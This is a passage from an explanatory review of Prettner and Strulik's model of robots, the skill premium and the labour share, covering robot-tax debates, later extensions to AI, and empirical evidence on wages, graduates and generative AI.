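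To make their results comparable with Prettner and Strulik's, Angelini and colleagues used the same measure of welfare, which counts only the people alive at the time. They point out that this measure ignores the benefit that later generations get from today's research. Since firms in the model already do too little research, counting those generations would probably strengthen the case for lower robot taxes.

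João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles recommend the opposite timing in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). They would tax robots now and stop once today's routine workers have retired. Older routine workers chose their occupation before robots became cheap and can no longer switch, while younger people can still choose a different one. The government in their model cannot tell routine workers from others, so it cannot tax one group and pay the other directly. A robot tax helps indirectly by narrowing the wage gap between them.

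Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) also gives little support to a permanent tax. In his model, the best robot tax for the United States is positive but brings only small gains, and it becomes negligible as robots get cheaper, even though inequality rises.

Much of the disagreement is about whether there will always be workers trapped in jobs that robots can do. In the model by Guerreiro and his co-authors, the robot tax can end once the trapped workers retire. Prettner and Strulik's model assumes that every new generation includes people who can never get a degree, so this reason for the tax would remain. How long the tax should last then depends on whether some people really are unable to get a degree.

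### Who uses the model

On 14 August 2025, the economics database RePEc listed 82 citations of Prettner and Strulik's journal article. In January 2026, it listed 25 for the 2019 working paper, though some works may appear in both counts.

Most of the citing works are by economists who build models of growth and automation, or who apply them to ageing, pensions and taxes. Others measure the effects of robots in places such as China, Colombia and Germany. Prettner, Strulik or both wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 69 works listed as citing the article in May 2026. Some citations have little to do with the model, including one in a study of how 19th-century wars affected education in Latin America. A count of 82 citations therefore shows that specialists know the article, but is weak evidence of how many accept its conclusions.

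The article has also reached policy advisers. When Prettner presented the model in 2019 at WIFO, the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, the discussant Julia Bock-Schappelwein considered what it meant for education and training in Austria. World Commerce Review's *Fostering a sustainable digital transformation* cites the article for the claim that a robot tax would reduce income per head and living standards. This claim is a simplification, because average income can fall while low-skilled workers gain. The piece also raises the more practical objection that it is fairly clear what counts as a robot on an assembly line, but not which algorithms should count when software writes text or code.

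Angelini and colleagues have done more than most to test the model, changing one assumption at a time to see which results still hold. However, they kept its production side, including the assumption that machines do not reduce low-skilled workers' pay.

### What the authors changed

Prettner and Strulik's later papers relax several of the original assumptions. Krenz, Prettner and Strulik (2018; journal version 2021) add foreign production in *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*. Firms that moved work to low-wage countries can bring it back when robots become productive enough. But robots do most of the returning work, so low-skilled workers at home gain neither jobs nor higher pay, while graduates' pay rises. A politician may therefore bring factories home without helping the workers who lost their jobs when the factories left.

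The original model also left out service work. In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) model one kind of it, paid household work in the United States from 1900 to 2020. Until about 1960, new household machines reduced the demand for servants. After that, automation in firms raised the skill premium, so high-skilled households could more easily afford to hire household help. Krenz and Strulik find supporting evidence in data on American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2020.

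Demand for servants gives low-skilled workers a way to benefit from growth that they lack in the original model, because graduates buy more of other people's time as they get richer. But this is an uncomfortable way to benefit, since the demand comes from the inequality itself.

Prettner's research has also moved from robots to AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Prettner weigh the possible gains from AI that could do all human work against the risk that it would cause human extinction. They find that even a small probability of extinction would justify large spending on AI safety.

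### When AI does graduates' work

The 2017 paper is inconsistent about AI. Early on, Prettner and Strulik set aside the possibility that AI could automate some high-skilled jobs, and say that including it would not change their main results. In the conclusion, they call the assumption that high-skilled work cannot be automated "a more serious simplification" and suggest that later models drop it.

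David Bloom, Prettner, Jamel Saadaoui and Mario Veruete did so in *Artificial Intelligence and the Skill Premium* (2025). They separate robots, which mainly replace low-skilled workers, from AI, which mainly does the work of high-skilled ones. In simplified form, their production function is

Y = [ (Ls^μ + R^μ)^(γ/μ) + (Lh^ρ + G^ρ)^(γ/ρ) ]^(1/γ)

R and G are the quantities of robots and AI, and Ls and Lh are the numbers of low-skilled and high-skilled workers. The first inner bracket is work that low-skilled people or robots can do, and the second is work that high-skilled people or AI can do. The exponents measure how easily one thing can replace another: μ for robots and low-skilled workers, ρ for AI and high-skilled workers, and γ for the two kinds of work. The closer an exponent is to 1, the easier the replacement.

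More AI lowers the skill premium if ρ is greater than γ, meaning that AI substitutes for high-skilled workers better than low-skilled workers do. The invented example below has four low-skilled workers, one high-skilled worker and no robots, with ρ at 1 and γ at 0.5.

| Units of AI | Output | Low-skilled wage | High-skilled wage | Skill premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

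AI competes with high-skilled workers and makes low-skilled workers more valuable, which reverses the pattern in Prettner and Strulik's model. If ρ were less than γ, more AI would instead raise the skill premium.

This example holds the numbers of workers fixed. If people could choose their education, as in Prettner and Strulik's model, a lower premium would lead fewer of them to go to college. There would then be more low-skilled workers, and they would lose part of their gain.

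AI that does research would change the 2017 model more deeply. In that model, only graduates can invent machines, so the ability ceiling limits the number of researchers. If AI could do the same work, research could expand without more people going to college. Displaced human researchers would move into production. In the 2017 equations, this would lower graduates' pay and raise that of low-skilled workers, who would have more managers and engineers to work with.

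The 2017 model assumes that no machine can do the work of graduates, but AI can already do some of it, such as writing computer code. This does not necessarily lower graduates' pay. A research project involves many tasks, and if AI does some of them cheaply while people still have to do the rest, each researcher can complete more projects and may become more valuable to an employer. AI would then substitute for researchers in particular tasks but complement them in the job as a whole. Their pay could fall if AI could also do the remaining tasks, or if laboratories needed fewer people to do them.

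## Evidence on robots, graduates' pay and the labour share

In Prettner and Strulik's model, new machines raise graduates' pay but leave low-skilled pay flat, so the skill premium widens and the labour share falls. Most of the economists who collected the relevant data had other theories in mind, so their results test the model only indirectly.

### Robots and low-skilled pay

The best-known evidence that robots lower pay comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared 722 local labour markets in the United States in the years before 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated exposure from the industries an area had before robots spread and how quickly each industry adopted them. They used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States, because American firms might have automated in response to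 problems at home.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages in an exposed area by 0.77% and the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points. The estimated national losses are smaller, at 0.42% and 0.2 points, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods. These national estimates depend on a model of trade between areas, so they are less certain than the local ones. Areas that later had many robots did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that an earlier decline explains the losses.

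Prettner and Strulik's equation does not allow for such a fall in pay, but the fall is small. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so robots lowered average wages by roughly 0.4% over that period. American men without degrees lost 10–20% of their real pay between 1980 and 2017, according to the Economics Observatory. Even if these men bore most of the fall in wages caused by robots, something else must explain most of their loss.

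The results for graduates fit the model less well. In their first estimates, from 2017, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced pay and employment among people without a college degree, but did not raise the pay of people with postgraduate degrees. This surprised them because many economists expect machines to make the most educated workers more productive. A comparison of local areas could miss such gains if the engineers and managers who benefit live far from the factories.

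Other machines had different effects from robots. Wages, if anything, rose where local industries invested more in computers or in equipment generally. Prettner and Strulik assume that every new type of machine does low-skilled work, which seems to be true of industrial robots but not of most equipment that firms buy.

Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at Work* (2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and reached a more positive conclusion. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and lowered prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, Robohub's summary of an earlier version, reports that average wages rose, while employers spent less on low-skilled workers and employed them for fewer hours. Comparing industries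 can miss the losses of people who leave an industry for worse jobs elsewhere, which comparing places is more likely to capture.

Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, collected 2,468 estimates of robots' effect on wages from 55 papers and found an overall effect close to zero, with no economically significant effect for any group of workers or countries. Logchies, Coupé and Reed (2024), in *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?*, had reached much the same answer from 52 studies. The two collections must overlap heavily, so each only weakly confirms the other.

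The United States may be an exception. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) also finds a minimal effect overall, but worse outcomes in the United States and in manufacturing. Jurkat and colleagues suggest that the American results look worse because researchers who study the United States tend to select negative estimates for publication.

Prettner and Strulik would expect the average effect of zero on low-skilled pay. They would also expect graduates to gain, but the same averages show no sizeable gain for any group. Most of the underlying studies compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they would miss a rise in graduates' pay that was spread across the whole country.

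### More graduates, and a premium that stopped climbing

About 17% of Americans aged 25 or over had a degree in 1980. The share was about 34% in 2017 and nearly 38% in 2022, according to the Census Bureau. This fits the model's prediction that the share of graduates rises.

In the model, the growth in the number of graduates should have raised the pay of people without degrees substantially, because they became scarcer. Between 1980 and 2017, the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rose by a factor of about 2.5. If researchers are ignored, the wage equation gives a 51% rise in low-skilled pay when α is 0.55, as in the first 2017 calibration, and a 20% rise when α is 0.80, as in the 2020 version. Instead, the pay of men without degrees fell by 10–20%, while women without degrees made modest gains.

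This is a bigger problem for the model than the robot estimates are. Prettner and Strulik set out to explain stagnant low-skilled pay, but their equation produces stagnation only when the share of graduates isn't changing. Weaker unions, import competition or a lower real minimum wage could have cancelled the pay gain from low-skilled workers becoming scarcer. People without degrees in 2017 may also have been less able, on average, than those in 1980, when many capable people did not go to college. But the model includes none of these forces, and all low-skilled workers in it earn the same whatever their ability.

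The graduate pay premium at first rose, as predicted. American graduates earned roughly 50% more than high-school graduates in 1979 and nearly 100% more by 2012, according to estimates David Autor published in 2014. Most of the increase came before 2000. Autor, Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2020 that pay differences by education explained 75% of the rise in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000, but only 38% from 2000 to 2017. They inferred that demand for graduates had begun to grow more slowly.

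More recently the premium has been roughly flat. In 2019, the median weekly pay of full-time workers with a bachelor's degree was 67% higher than that of those with only a high-school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2024 it was 66% higher. This measure gives a smaller gap than Autor's.

The model allows for a pause of this kind, or even a fall, if the number of graduates grows fast enough relative to invention. Invention slows in the second 2017 calibration. Britain may have had such a pause. Richard Blundell, David Green and Wenchao Jin found that the share of people with degrees tripled there between 1993 and 2015, while the graduate premium hardly changed. They attribute this to firms reorganising work to use the extra graduates, a response that Prettner and Strulik leave out of their model.

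The rise in low-paid Americans' wages after 2020 is harder to reconcile with Prettner and Strulik's model. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that these wages grew so fast after the pandemic that they reversed about a third of the increase since 1980 in the pay gap between workers near the top and near the bottom of the scale. The college premium fell too. Young workers without degrees were especially likely to leave for better-paid jobs, so employers had to raise pay to keep them. In the basic model, employers never underpay anyone, so a tight labour market cannot raise wages by correcting underpayment.

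The mix of jobs has moved closer to the one in the model. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) report that low-paid service work, which the model leaves out, has stopped growing, and that employment has fallen in low- and middle-paid occupations and risen in highly paid ones. They suggest technology as a possible cause, but low-paid jobs could also be disappearing because the tight labour market made them expensive to fill.

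### The labour share

Workers received 53.8% of output in the American non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. For most of the 20th century the share had been above 60%.

Europe's labour share has also declined since 2000, apart from a temporary peak during the financial crisis. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, put the average across regions at about 52% between 2000 and 2017. This figure counts only what employees earn, while the American one adds an estimate for the self-employed, so the gap between them doesn't show that European workers get a smaller share.

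That estimate is disputed because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin argued in 2013 that about a third of the decline in the official American figure came from understating the labour income of the self-employed. In 2020, Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng attributed the whole American decline to a change in the national accounts, which now treat spending on research and software as investment. This treatment adds to measured output and counts the addition as income for capital. Prettner and Strulik might reasonably answer that their model predicts a growing return on research, however the accounts classify it.

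Economists who accept that the labour share has fallen disagree about why. Firms with little competition can charge more above their costs and keep the difference as profit. Large firms that need few workers may also have taken business from smaller ones. Trade, weaker unions and an ageing population are other possible causes. Market power partly fits Prettner and Strulik's model, in which machine makers charge high prices while their patents last. But it could also lower the labour share without any new machines, for example if two supermarket chains merged.

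Robots probably account for some of the decline, though the studies disagree. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a lower labour share in American industries that adopted more robots, while Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect across the 17 countries they studied. Oleš and colleagues studied the gap between output per worker and wages in European industries from 1995 to 2020, which widens whenever the labour share falls. A doubling of robots per worker was associated with a gap about 0.5% wider, so a fourfold increase would be associated with a gap only about 1% wider. The stock of robots grew fourfold in the United States and western Europe between 1993 and 2007. When Oleš and colleagues used robot adoption in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand to separate cause from effect, the estimates became less certain and one of the eight turned negative.

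Minniti and colleagues did a similar study of AI, using patents in up to 278 European regions. They report that a doubling of a region's AI patents per worker lowered the labour share by 0.5% to 1.6%, although their estimates are elasticities, which imply a fall of at most 1.1% for an exact doubling. They calculate that AI lowered the share by no more than about a third of a percentage point between 2000 and 2017.

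Other patents, including those for computing and flexible automation, were usually associated with a *higher* labour share in these regions. In Prettner and Strulik's model all research lowers the share, which seems too pessimistic given Prettner's later data. Minniti and colleagues think workers capture part of the profit from most inventions, but not from AI.

They also split the results by education for 2010 to 2017. AI patents reduced the income share of highly educated workers more than that of the least educated, as a later model of AI by Prettner, Bloom and others would suggest, but the difference is only about as large as its margin of error. A follow-up paper, *AI innovation and labor market polarization* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2026), found a clearer effect. AI lowered spending on high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled ones by nearly 7%, with about half of this coming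 from relative pay and half from employment.

Patents show where firms invent AI, which may be far from where people use it. The 2025 study's data also end five years before ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about programs that can write reports or computer code.

### Generative AI and graduates

So far, American data on newer AI look more like the robot model than like the European patent results. Johnston and Makridis (2026), in *AI, Output, and Employment*, used records covering nearly all American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compared industries within states by how much of the work AI could do, based on the jobs in each industry before the pandemic. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure, a typical difference between sectors, raised output by 7%. Employment rose by 4% where people probably have to work with the AI, but did not change significantly where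 AI can do the work alone.

Makridis and Johnston give different figures in an essay about the research, with output up by about 10% and total wages by 4.8%. If workers start with 60% of output, their share would fall to about 57%, a drop of three percentage points. Makridis and Johnston put the drop at five points, apparently because they mistook a 5% fall for a five-point one. If output rose by only 7%, the drop would be closer to one point. A fall in labour's share matches Prettner and Strulik's prediction, but its size is very uncertain.

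AI also widened the graduate pay premium in these data. By 2023–2024, the same difference in exposure had raised graduates' hourly pay by 1.4%, compared with 0.46% for people without degrees.

There is reason to doubt that AI caused these effects, because they begin in 2021, when few firms had the relevant tools. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, date the rapid spread of generative AI from late 2022. Makridis and Johnston point to early business products such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, but it is hard to see how these could have raised output so much so soon. The pandemic may explain some of the effects, since jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home, and these did unusually well at the time. Johnston and Makridis control for changes that affect a whole state or a whole industry in a given year, but not for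 everything that could make the same industry fare differently in Texas and Oklahoma.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that after generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to those in less exposed occupations, even when they compared workers within the same firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces work rather than assisting with it, and pay hardly changed.

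Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that exposed occupations also differ in how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how well the work can be done remotely. Results can also depend on the measure of exposure. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five measures and found no clear sign that AI was raising unemployment. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on workers' pay or hours. Makridis and Johnston reply that collective agreements cover about 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of Americans, so Danish wages may be slow to react.

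Brynjolfsson and his co-authors made their comparison within firms, which partly answers the objection, since a firm that over-hired in general would cut jobs of every kind. It doesn't rule out that firms had over-hired junior programmers in particular. Young graduates' difficulties also began before AI. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that young graduates' advantage over high-school graduates in finding work had been shrinking since about 2000.

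If AI is part of the explanation, its effects depend on workers' experience as much as their education, but Prettner and Strulik's model does not distinguish workers by experience. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, find a precedent in robots, which in the United States mostly took over tasks done by junior workers. Industries where this happened lost more jobs, their workforces aged, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In their theory, automating junior work also discourages people from entering a career, because more of the reward comes late. The supply of experienced workers then shrinks, and if the machines save firms little money, total output can fall in the long run. Output cannot fall this way in Prettner and Strulik's model, because nobody in it has to learn on the job.

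AI is unlikely to explain why the American college premium narrowed after 2020, because the narrowing began before ChatGPT and came from fast wage growth among people without degrees rather than falling pay among graduates. AI could still narrow the premium later, as it has in the European regions Minniti and colleagues studied. The usual statistics may be slow to show this because they compare the pay of people in work. If firms keep their experienced graduates and stop hiring new ones, the average pay of employed graduates could even rise while a degree becomes less valuable to new graduates.
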